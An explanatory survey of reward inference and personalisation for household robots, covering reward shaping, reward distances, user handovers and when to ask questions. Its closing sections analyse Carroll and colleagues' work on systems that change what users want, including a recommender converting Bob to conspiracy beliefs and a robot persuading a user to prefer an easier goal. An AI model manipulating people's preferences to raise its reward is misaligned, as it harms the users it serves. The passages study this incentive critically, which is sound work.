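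When users compare two routes and pick the better one, a user who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Suppose a user prefers the book to the cup and the cup to nothing, and the robot must choose between a sure cup and an even chance of the book or nothing. It should take the cup if the cup is worth 0.6 of the book, and gamble if the cup is worth 0.4. An error-free user would rank the three outcomes the same way in both cases, so the robot can't use that ranking to decide. A user with Boltzmann noise makes more mistakes when two routes are close in value, so the robot can infer the gap from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

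Asking the user about parts of routes also helps. If every episode in the corridor starts in cell 3, a potential adds −Φ(3) to every complete route, so comparing complete routes can't reveal it. Asking the user to compare a single step with doing nothing would reveal the shaping reward for that step. Combining types of evidence reduces the ambiguity only if each type rules out rewards that the others allow, and most types allow similar rewards when the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest gathering evidence from several environments.

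### When the controls change

Suppose the robot infers a reward for B that depends only on the cell and the button pressed. Pressing "right" gives 0 in every cell, and pressing "left" gives −0.81, −0.171 and −0.19 in cells 2, 3 and 4. These are the advantages of each action under B's best policy. The reward explains B's behaviour perfectly, because always pressing "right" gives a total of 0 and any press of "left" makes the total negative.

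Now someone swaps the controls, so that "right" moves the robot left. The robot retrains on the inferred reward, which still penalises only the "left" button. It presses "right" twice and reaches the cup, so B loses the full 0.9. With a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5, retraining would have taught the robot to press "left" and fetch the book.

In the original corridor, the inferred reward is B's true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is B's optimal values. The robot failed after the swap because it attached the inferred numbers to the buttons, which built each button's old effect into the reward. The shaping term alone would not have caused the failure, since the 1999 theorem holds for any dynamics. If the robot had attached the −0.171 to moving from cell 3 to cell 2, whichever button caused the move, it would still have fetched the book.

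Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a reward "entangled" with the dynamics. They call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics. They prove that if the true and inferred rewards both depend only on the state, and the inferred reward reproduces a maximum-entropy user's behaviour in one suitable environment, then the two rewards differ only by a constant. The inferred reward is therefore disentangled.

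They also claim the converse, that a disentangled reward must depend on the state alone. This is true for rewards that are functions of the state and the action. If every action in a state leads to the same next state, and the true reward depends only on the state, then all the actions are equally good and the inferred reward must treat them alike. But the claim is too strong for rewards that may also depend on the next state, because adding a potential produces a disentangled reward of that kind. The later paper *f-IRL* (2020) repeats the claim in the same form.

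The corridor is not a suitable environment in the sense of the first theorem. Suppose we add 0.9 to B's true reward for every step into cell 2 or 4, and subtract 1 for every step into cell 1, 3 or 5. The robot starts in cell 3 and alternates between even and odd cells, so each gain of 0.9 is followed by a loss of 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9. The two cancel, so B's behaviour cannot reveal the change. But if the robot later gets a "stay" button, it will wait beside the book in cell 4 forever, because collecting 0.9 on every step gives a discounted total of 9, while taking the book earns 1 − 1 = 0.

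The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that a chain of links connect all states. Two states are linked if the user could reach either of them in one step from the same state. In the corridor, odd cells are linked only to odd cells and even cells only to even ones. If B had had a "stay" button during the demonstrations, all the cells would have been connected, and B's refusal to wait in cell 4 would have ruled out the false reward.

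The method that Fu and colleagues propose trains a classifier to distinguish the user's steps from the robot's, and rewards the robot for steps that look like the user's. Without further restrictions, the classifier learns the advantages. They therefore give its score the form

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

so that h can absorb any potential, and keep only g as the reward. In small random environments with 16 states, g recovered the true reward. When the reward could also depend on the action, the method learned the advantages instead, and after the dynamics changed, the resulting policy was only slightly better than random.

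In one maze, the way round a wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right in the test. Only the method with a state-only reward reached the target consistently. In a harder test, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". A policy copied from the healthy ant then scored −58.8. The ant retrained on the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. The inferred reward still captured the goal, but the ant performed much better when trained on the true reward, scoring 315.5.

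The restriction also lowers performance when nothing changes. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version 1,839.8. A state-only reward cannot depend on the actions themselves, for example by penalising effort, which may explain some of the gap.

If rewards may also depend on the outcome of an action, most guarantees for a new environment no longer hold. Before the swap, pressing "right" in cell 3 never led to cell 2, so B's behaviour gave no evidence about the reward for that combination. After the swap, pressing "right" there always leads to cell 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics differ, an inferred reward that fits the demonstrations can have any expected value in the new environment.

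Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny difference is enough. Suppose pressing "right" now moves the robot left one time in a hundred. An inferred reward of −1,000 for that slip would fit the old behaviour and lower the expected reward for pressing "right" by 10, far more than the book is worth. A real algorithm would probably not infer −1,000 for an event absent from the demonstrations, but that would be because the algorithm is biased towards moderate values, since the demonstrations don't rule out −1,000.

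A change in the discount factor causes the same problem. Suppose the reward is 21 for reaching the book, 20 for reaching the cup and 2 for every other step. At γ = 0.9, fetching the book from cell 3 is worth 20.9, while fetching the cup and pacing forever are each worth 20, so this reward explains B's behaviour. A robot that plans with this reward and γ = 0.99 would value the book at about 22.8 and pacing at 200, so it would pace forever.

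### When the model of the user is wrong

All of these results assume that the behavioural model is correct. Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the model are harmless, and the answer depends on the model. If the model assumes optimal behaviour, no error is harmless. If B slips once and steps left in cell 3, an observer who believes that B acts optimally has to conclude that left is as good as right.

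Errors matter less in the Boltzmann model, where a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward and so preserves the ranking of policies. An observer who assumed a β of 5 for Louis instead of 10 would infer gaps twice as large between the locations but rank them the same way. The observer can make a wider range of errors and still infer the right optimal policies, as long as the user takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If Louis chose location 3 most often and picked among the others at random, the observer would still identify his favourite but would wrongly conclude that he valued the others equally. The maximum-entropy model similarly tolerates a wrong weight on randomness.

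Errors about the user's dynamics or discount factor are much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in either can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. This matters in practice because standard methods assume exponential discounting, whereas many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and more slowly later.

The behavioural model is hard to learn along with the reward because different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. Someone who wants the book and always chooses well behaves exactly like someone who wants to avoid it and always chooses badly. As Skalse and Abate note, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out such unsatisfactory solutions.

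### Distances between rewards

An inferred reward will rarely equal the true one, so a designer needs to know how much true reward a policy trained on it could lose. The largest difference between the two rewards on any step, which gave the general bound in the first section, predicts this loss poorly. Doubling A's reward produces a large difference but no loss. A reward close to 0 and its negative differ very little, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. Better distance measures remove changes that do not affect how policies are ranked before comparing the rewards.

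EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, describe its two steps. The first replaces each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and S and S′ have the same distribution. If R is a shaping reward, all the potentials cancel and C is 0. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two results and turns it into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). This lies between 0 and 1 and ignores positive scaling.

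STARC distances (from "standardised reward comparison") also remove redistribution. One version described by Skalse and Abate replaces each reward with the vector of advantages it gives for a fixed policy, which shaping does not change. It then divides each vector by its length, which removes scaling, and takes half the straight-line distance between the two results.

In the corridor, we can take always-left as the fixed policy. Stepping left then has an advantage of 0 under both rewards. Stepping right from cells 2, 3 and 4 has advantages of −0.19, −0.171 and −0.81 under A's reward, and 0, 0 and 1 under B's. After scaling, these become approximately (−0.22, −0.20, −0.95) for A and (0, 0, 1) for B, so the distance is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

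Skalse and Abate prove that these distances limit the loss from both sides. Suppose we use one reward to choose between two policies and judge the choice by the user's reward. The loss is at most

U × (user's best value − user's worst value) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. There are also always two policies for which the loss is at least a smaller constant L times the same product. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The table applies this to robots that start in cell 3 and rely on A's reward, with losses as a share of the gap between the user's best and worst values.

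| User's weights on cups and books | STARC distance from A | Loss from A's best policy | Largest loss from choosing between two policies by A's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.37 | 0% | 67% |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.95 | 33% | 100% |
| 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

For the user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A's best policy loses nothing, yet the distance is 0.37 because it also covers choices between poor policies. Under A's reward, fetching the book and pacing forever both score 0, so a robot that relied on that reward might pace instead of fetching the book and lose this user 0.36 out of a possible 0.54. A small STARC distance therefore guarantees a small loss, but an old optimal policy can still be useful when the distance is large.

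The distance between two rewards holds only for the dynamics used to compute it. With the normal controls, the distance between B's true reward and the inferred reward based on buttons is 0. After the controls are swapped, it is 0.78 when the fixed policy is to always press "right".

EPIC gives only an upper bound on the loss and does not use the environment's dynamics. A related distance, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), does use them, but Skalse and Abate note that the 2022 paper introducing it does not prove that it bounds the loss. STARC's stronger guarantee requires estimates of a policy's values, which can take about as much computation as training a policy, as Nyanhongo and colleagues point out. They also report that in earlier tests, STARC tracked the worst-case loss only marginally better than EPIC and DARD.

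*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances when the true rewards are available, because they can test an inferred reward without training a policy. A real user's true reward is unknown, but a designer could still compare the rewards inferred for two users to judge whether one user's policy might suit the other. Errors in either inferred reward would affect the distance.

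Another practical problem with EPIC is that it averages over steps between all pairs of states, including impossible ones. On a 10-by-10 grid there are at least 10,000 such steps, but a robot that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the effect of missing steps in a simulation with eight states, where every reward was 1 plus a random potential. EPIC's first stage should turn all of these rewards into the same numbers, and it did so when every step was in the sample. Across 1,000 trials, its result for one step had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the steps were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

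A proposed distance called SRRD estimates most of its averages from steps the robot has actually made. On a 20-by-20 grid where the robot could move only to neighbouring cells, SRRD was much better at recognising equivalent rewards than EPIC, which was only slightly better than a comparison that did not remove potentials.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also tested whether the distances could identify which agent a reward came from, in seven domains that included the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records. They used hand-written rewards and rewards inferred by three methods of inverse reinforcement learning. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward type. With hand-written rewards in a drone-combat simulation, SRRD's accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 67.2% for EPIC. The gain was usually smaller for inferred rewards, possibly because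 they also differ by more than potentials. In StarCraft II with the method of Fu and colleagues, for example, accuracy was 77.0% with SRRD and 75.3% with EPIC. The experiment measured how accurately the distances can be used to identify an agent, which is easier than predicting how much one agent's policy would lose under another agent's reward.

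## Robots whose users change

Suppose user A moves out, user B moves in, and the household robot stays. The results so far suggest what the robot can keep and what it has to learn again. This is partly inference, because most of the results come from simulated tasks and none of the experiments followed a household robot from one owner to the next.

The robot can keep its model of the dynamics and its motor skills, since the rooms and its own motors work as before. The successor features of its old policies also remain valid, because they do not depend on the reward weights. If B cares about the same features as A, the robot only has to learn B's weights.

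Safety limits can often stay the same too. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) describes a way to personalise a robot using only plans that its fixed constraints allow, and demonstrates it on a feeding arm. In the project's web study, 60 people answered questions about preferences such as how much the robot should talk and how they would signal that they were ready. Their answers varied substantially, so a new user may well want different behaviour within the same limits.

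The features need checking too, since "cup delivered" may have meant delivering A's blue mug. *EgoAsk* (2026) treats an object's owner, its proper place and the routines that involve it as knowledge about a particular user. Users can also share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, includes preferences about a movement's path and the strategy for a task. If B wants the cup carried upright, the robot needs a new feature, which its stored successor features have no entry for. If it has a record of its past steps that includes the cup's angle, it can calculate the new feature for each step and learn the missing entries without moving.

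A person can also be part of the dynamics. *GRACE* (2025) concerns robots that adapt to how far each user can move, for example when handing them an object. A movement that puts a bottle in user A's hand may leave it out of user B's reach. Successor features learned with user A would then be wrong for user B, even if both wanted the same thing.

### Noticing the change

Sometimes nobody tells the robot that its user has changed. Suppose A and B take turns living in a flat and swap on average once every four weeks, and the robot sees only which object the occupant picks up each evening. A picks up the cup on 90% of evenings and the book on the others, while B does the reverse. After a long run of cups, the chance that B has just arrived is about 1 in 28, or odds of 1 to 27. The occupant is nine times as likely to pick up the book if it is B, so an evening with the book raises the odds to 1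 to 3, a probability of 25%. Ignoring the small chance of another swap, a second evening in a row with the book raises the probability to 75%, and a third raises it to 96%.

A robot that switched to B's weights after one evening would be wrong three times out of four, and one that waited until the third evening would serve B badly until then. *AdaHome* (2026) examines this problem in a smart-home assistant, where some users depart from a habit temporarily and others change it for good. One baseline, which stored past interactions and retrieved those most similar to the current instruction, was right 52.5% of the time when preferences were stable. After a lasting change, it needed only two turns on average to settle on the new preference, but it adapted in just 30% of cases.

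A robot that recognised its user would avoid most of this guesswork. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), participants suggested that a feeding robot should learn their voice so that it could tell them apart from others at the table. They also wanted a mode for teaching it their preferences. One participant did not want the robot to know about users' disabilities, which is a problem for systems that adapt to what a person can physically do. This objection also suggests that, before B moves in, A might want the robot to delete some of what it has learned.

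A robot can also discard old evidence. In *PARAssist*, Aliasghari and Nejat (2026) describe a service robot that estimates the physical and mental demands of tasks by comparing those a user does alone with those for which the user requests help. It uses only the last few days of data. They intend this short window for gradual changes in one person, such as a decline in physical condition. After a handover from user A to user B, the robot would adapt slowly. With a 14-day window and equally active users, half of the examples would still be A's after B's first week.

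### Inferring the new weights

Once the robot knows that someone new is there, it can try to infer the weights from what that person does. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023) did this in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained an agent to act well under many different sets of weights, then trained a neural network to infer each set from the reward totals the agent earned under it. They added unnecessary steps to 75% of the network's training examples so that it would tolerate clumsy demonstrators. The network could then infer the weights behind a new demonstration in under a second, whereas two older methods had to repeat their training for every new demonstrator.

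In a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten treasures, the network estimated a weight on treasure within the correct range for all ten, even when the demonstrators wasted a step or two. The older methods did so for eight or nine. But some of these ranges are wide. A demonstrator who goes for the most valuable treasure, for instance, could place any weight from 0.51 to 1 on treasure, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how that person would make other trade-offs.

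A harder task involved gathering coloured items alongside a second agent that wanted only the red ones. A "cooperative" demonstrator had a weight of 0.30 on red items, but the network inferred 0.07 from optimal demonstrations. It inferred almost the same weights for demonstrators described as cooperative, fair and generous. All the demonstrators were trained agents, and Lu and colleagues leave human demonstrations to future work.

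Users can also rank examples. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) model a user's reward as a weighted sum of features and assume that the user ranks behaviours with Boltzmann noise (β = 1). After each ranking, the robot updates its belief about the weights.

After a handover, the speed of this method depends on the robot's initial belief. Suppose the robot considers only A's and B's weights possible, and asks the new user to choose between a delivered cup and a delivered book, each worth 0.9 to the person who wants it. Under the model, B picks the book with probability e^0.9/(e^0.9 + 1), or about 71%, and A picks it 29% of the time. Each choice of the book therefore multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 2.5. If the robot starts from even odds, one such choice makes B the more likely user, but if it is still 99% sure it serves A, it needs six in a row.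 The robot should therefore keep the features it learned with A but give up its confidence about the weights.

The most informative examples differ greatly from one another but score equally well under the robot's current reward estimate. Once that estimate is nearly right, such examples tend to have low rewards, so users see poor behaviour and may conclude that the robot isn't improving. CMA-ES, a standard search method, instead shows variations on the current favourite, which improve over time but are hard to tell apart. Dennler and colleagues combine the two approaches by drawing many variations, sorting them into clusters and showing the centre of each cluster.

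In a test of the methods, 100 simulated users each ranked four behaviours 30 times. With four features, the purely informative questions gave the most accurate weights. Their similarity to the true weights averaged 0.93, compared with 0.88 for the combined method. With 32 features, the combined method did better, averaging 0.52 compared with 0.37 for the informative method. It also chose each question in about 5 milliseconds, while the informative method took more than 6 seconds.

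### Weights that change during use

The user's weights may change in the time it takes to collect rankings. *Learning What Matters Now* presents an agent that re-estimates them as it acts. A neural network maps the last few observations to a probability distribution over weights. The agent draws eight candidates from this distribution and acts on the one with the highest predicted value.

The first test environment is a queue for food, where the agent can wait or push in and must balance fairness against its remaining energy. New arrivals, slower service or a sudden loss of energy can disrupt its plans. The second is a maze, where the remaining time can shrink by 30%, new hazards can appear, and moving can start to use twice as much energy. The table shows average returns and success rates over 200 test episodes for each of ten training runs.

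| Learner | Queue, return | Queue, success | Maze, return | Maze, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | −4.19 | 10.1% | 16.15 | 1.1% |
| Weights set by a rule for each event | −3.54 | 25.1% | 10.36 | 0.0% |
| Inferred weights | 10.34 | 40.0% | 30.16 | 59.0% |
| Trained on success alone | −5.64 | 46.9% | −15.28 | 61.1% |
| Told about events, time and energy | 14.41 | 49.3% | 40.33 | 62.9% |

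Inferring the weights clearly works better than fixing them. On a modified version of Half-Cheetah, the agent succeeded in 81% of episodes, compared with 53% for the rule-based weights and nearly 100% for the learner that received the extra information. An ordinary learner trained only to succeed had higher success rates than the agent in both environments, but its returns were poor.

These weights are the agent's own, and no human users took part. Applying the method directly to a user's wishes would be a mistake, because the agent prefers weights with a high expected return. In cell 4 of the corridor, the weights of a user who wants only the book have a value of 1, and those of a user who wants only the cup have a value of 0.81. If both came up as candidates, the robot would pick the first and conclude that its user wanted the book, only because the book was closer. An agent setting its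 own priorities may reasonably favour what it can achieve, but a user's wishes don't depend on where the robot is.

### Experiments with people and physical robots

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) used a Kuri, a small wheeled robot, with an added screen and backpack. Twenty-five participants, aged 19 to 43, each designed four kinds of signal for it, then solved a word-search puzzle while the robot found and brought items, each labelled with a word to look for. All the participants created signals they liked in all four categories and collected every item. This shows that people without special training can set up a robot to suit themselves. But because everyone collected every item, the puzzle results can't be used to measure how much worse they would have done with someone else's signals.

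Dennler and colleagues tested their ranking method on two physical robots. Participants taught a JACO arm how to hand them an object and taught Blossom, a small social robot, to make expressive gestures. Each participant tried the competing methods, and they preferred the combined one for finding the behaviour they wanted. This is better evidence than the simulations, because real users' preferences may not be weighted sums of the robot's features.

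The handover study in *GRACE* used a television remote, a prescription bottle and a water bottle, chosen from a list of objects that people with the motor neurone disease ALS most want a robot to fetch. All five users ranked the personalised method highest for personalisation. Their sense of agency and safety improved, and they took a more active physical part in the handovers, while task success did not fall. Five users are too few to estimate how much a typical user would gain.

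In all three studies the robot adapted to a person who was present and willing to take part. None of the studies measured what a second user loses by inheriting the first user's settings. A direct test would give each participant the previous participant's robot and compare it with one that had not adapted to anyone.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Many recent robots accept spoken or written instructions. If B says "bring me the book" on the first day, the robot doesn't need demonstrations or a week of evenings to learn the goal. User C can ask the robot to sweep cell 4 even if nobody listed sweeping as a feature, as long as the robot has the skill. Language can also supply weights. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) infers a user's weights from demonstrations, comparisons of routes, or an instruction, and passes them as input to a policy.

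*CarryOn* (2026) tests a language-instructed robot arm on preferences that persist and change. In a sandwich-making task, users stated preferences in conversations that also contained irrelevant remarks, and later revised those preferences. The robot followed the revisions in 20 of 24 subtasks, a small sample. This score counts whether the robot chose the right subtask under the user's preferences, so it measures planning more than manual skill. In another task, the robot packed items such as a cap, an umbrella or a charger for two users with different homes and habits.

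Most requests leave something out. In an example from Aliasghari and Nejat, a university receptionist says, "Hey robot, assist the student." Their system lists the tasks the receptionist could mean, scores each for relevance to the situation and for the user's preference, and suggests the task with the highest product of the two scores. If printing a map has a relevance of 0.8 and a preference of 0.3, and escorting the student has 0.5 and 0.9, the products are 0.24 and 0.45, so the robot offers to escort the student. Escorting has the higher preference score because this receptionist has tended to ask for help with jobs that involve walking. A different receptionist at the same desk might have meant the map, and a robot still using the first receptionist's preference scores would suggest the wrong task.

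The scores also rest on the assumption that a user who does a task alone doesn't want help with it. This assumption could fail when the user changes, because a new user may not know that the robot can do the task. Since the user makes the final choice, such an error usually results in an unwelcome suggestion, which is much less serious than an unwelcome action.

Language alone does not determine which user has authority over a robot. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) considers an assistive robot assessing an older person's frailty when the patient and the caregiver disagree about whether to repeat a test. Its method represents each person's reasons and the robot's observations as arguments that support or attack an option, then computes which option is better supported. New arguments can change the result without retraining, but someone still has to choose each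 argument's initial weight.

The guarantees from earlier sections assume a given reward, so they do not cover translating a user's instruction into one. If the robot wrongly takes "tidy up" to mean "put everything in the cupboard", even perfect planning will not correct the mistake.

### Acting or asking

A robot that is unsure can ask, but questions take time and attention. Suppose the robot is in cell 3 and believes that its user wants the book with probability p and the cup with probability 1 − p. The right object is worth 0.9 and the wrong one 0. If the robot acts on the likelier wish, it can expect 0.9 times the larger of p and 1 − p. If it asks at a cost of c and gets a truthful answer, it can expect 0.9 − c. It should therefore ask when

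c < 0.9 × min(p, 1 − p).

After one evening with the book in the flat that A and B share, the chance that B had arrived was 25%. The occupant therefore wants the book the next day with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Fetching the cup without asking is worth 0.63, while asking is worth 0.8 when c = 0.1, so the robot asks. If it had recognised A's voice, p would be 0.1 and the limit on c would be 0.09, so asking would not be worthwhile.

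The limit changes with the circumstances:

| Situation, with p = 0.3 | Ask if c is below |
|---|---|
| The answer is always right | 0.27 |
| The robot understands the answer correctly 90% of the time | 0.18 |
| The robot understands the answer correctly 80% of the time | 0.09 |
| The answer is always right, and the wrong object does as much harm as the right one does good | 0.54 |

A robot that mishears one answer in five should act without asking if a question carries a penalty of 0.1. Asking is worth a much larger penalty when the robot might bring the wrong medicine.

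The limit also depends on whether the user complains about wrong deliveries. Suppose the user's wish stays the same for ten evenings, each counted equally. If the user complains, the robot makes the mistake only once, and the limit remains 0.27. If the user says nothing, the robot may repeat the mistake every evening, and the limit rises to 2.7. Asking one question at the start is therefore most valuable with users who rarely complain.

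The burden of a question, c, also depends on who has to answer it. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) reports a study that tested whether giving feedback in ordinary language made it less burdensome for ten adults with severe physical impairments to state their preferences. They watched videos of a robot in a simulated kitchen and could respond by speech, text or another accessible method. Their preferences concerned the robot's speed, how often it gave notifications and how close it came. For someone who finds typing or speaking exhausting, c may be high, but so may the harm from a robot that comes too close.

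### When the robot can change what the user wants

All of these calculations treat the user's wishes as something the robot discovers, but the robot may also change them. For example, bringing tea every evening may turn the user into a tea drinker. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It adds a variable θ to the ordinary process to represent the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can be good under one θ and bad under another. The system's actions can change θ as well as the physical state.

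In the main example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob assigns a reward of −100 to being shown them. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns +100 instead. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The natural Bob would never want to be shown the theories, even if he became a believer, while the believing Bob would always want to be shown them, so no policy is best for both.

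We can compare the two policies over ten steps, starting with the natural Bob and counting doing nothing as 0.

| Whose wishes count | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |

The robot has an incentive to convert Bob if its objective counts his present wishes at each step, even though such an objective seems respectful. The robot loses 100 in reward at the first step, recovers it at the second, and makes a net gain from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's wishes at that moment.

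Counting only Bob's later wishes is even worse, because it leaves his original objections out of the total. Even with a single step, showing him the material scores +100. This objective is attractive because people often judge more wisely in retrospect, but that holds only if the system did not shape their judgment.

Optimising for Bob's initial wishes would protect the natural Bob. But if Bob had started as a believer, the same objective would keep him one, and draw him back if he changed his mind. Pursuing someone's initial wishes can also cause them to lose those wishes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. Once he is one, he dislikes it, with a reward of −10 per step, yet a system optimising for his initial wishes would go on encouraging him for ever.

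A household robot could face a milder version of this problem. In another example from the same paper, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Refusing would override her current wishes, but complying would defeat the purpose of her first request. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about health might be easier than helping her eat well.

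Carroll and colleagues also prove that a long planning horizon can create an incentive to influence the user's reward function. Consider a deterministic process with two reward functions, where one action switches permanently from the first to the second. Suppose a policy is judged by its total reward, with each step scored by the reward function in force at that step. If the best average reward per step is higher after the switch than without it, and the planning horizon is long enough, every optimal policy will make the switch, because the continuing gain eventually exceeds any reward lost in switching.

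In the corridor, suppose the robot starts each evening in cell 2, where fetching the cup is worth 1 to someone who wants it and fetching the book is worth 0.81 to B. Suppose it could also spend one evening persuading B to prefer the cup, during which B gets nothing. Over five evenings, fetching books earns 4.05 and persuasion earns 4. Over six, the totals are 4.86 and 5. A robot that plans a week ahead would therefore persuade B to prefer the cup. No one has observed this in a household robot, but it requires only that the new preference be slightly easier to satisfy and that the robot have enough time to benefit from the change.

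A shorter horizon would remove this motive but can create others. A system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, because users click immediately and lose trust only later.

Each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare can either encourage undesirable influence or make the system too cautious. Their most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the acceptable policies, it picks one that cannot be improved under one of these reward functions without doing worse under another. In the corridor example, ParetoUD would let the robot fetch the cup for someone who might come to want the book, because an unwanted cup is worth 0, the same as no delivery. If the person might come to find an unwanted cup slightly annoying, the robot could no longer fetch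 it. For Bob, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

Doing nothing is also hard to define in a home. If a person relies on a robot to eat, switching it off is a drastic intervention, and almost any behaviour would look good by comparison. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is hard to choose. They also assume that the designer already knows every reward function and how actions change them. Their examples are deliberately tiny, which is enough to show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

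*Constructive Alignment* (2026) interprets ParetoUD's result as evidence that robustness alone makes alignment trivial, because a system that must satisfy a user's every possible future self may be left with nothing to do. It calls for standards on how people's evaluations should develop while they live with a system that adapts to them. We would need such standards to judge, for instance, whether B's new taste for tea came from pleasant evenings or from pressure. The formal model cannot determine this, since Carroll and colleagues show that a different story about Bob with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome.

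Even asking a question can influence a user. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether the wording of a question could bring people's stated preferences closer to the mathematical model that a learning algorithm assumes. In a task with random outcomes, two wordings each moved the answers towards the intended model, though one of the shifts was not statistically significant. The wordings were meant to make the answers easier to interpret, not to change what people wanted. But a robot that asks "Shall I bring the cup, as usual?" may get a different answer from one that asks "What would you like?" The rule for acting or asking assumes that the answer would be the same.
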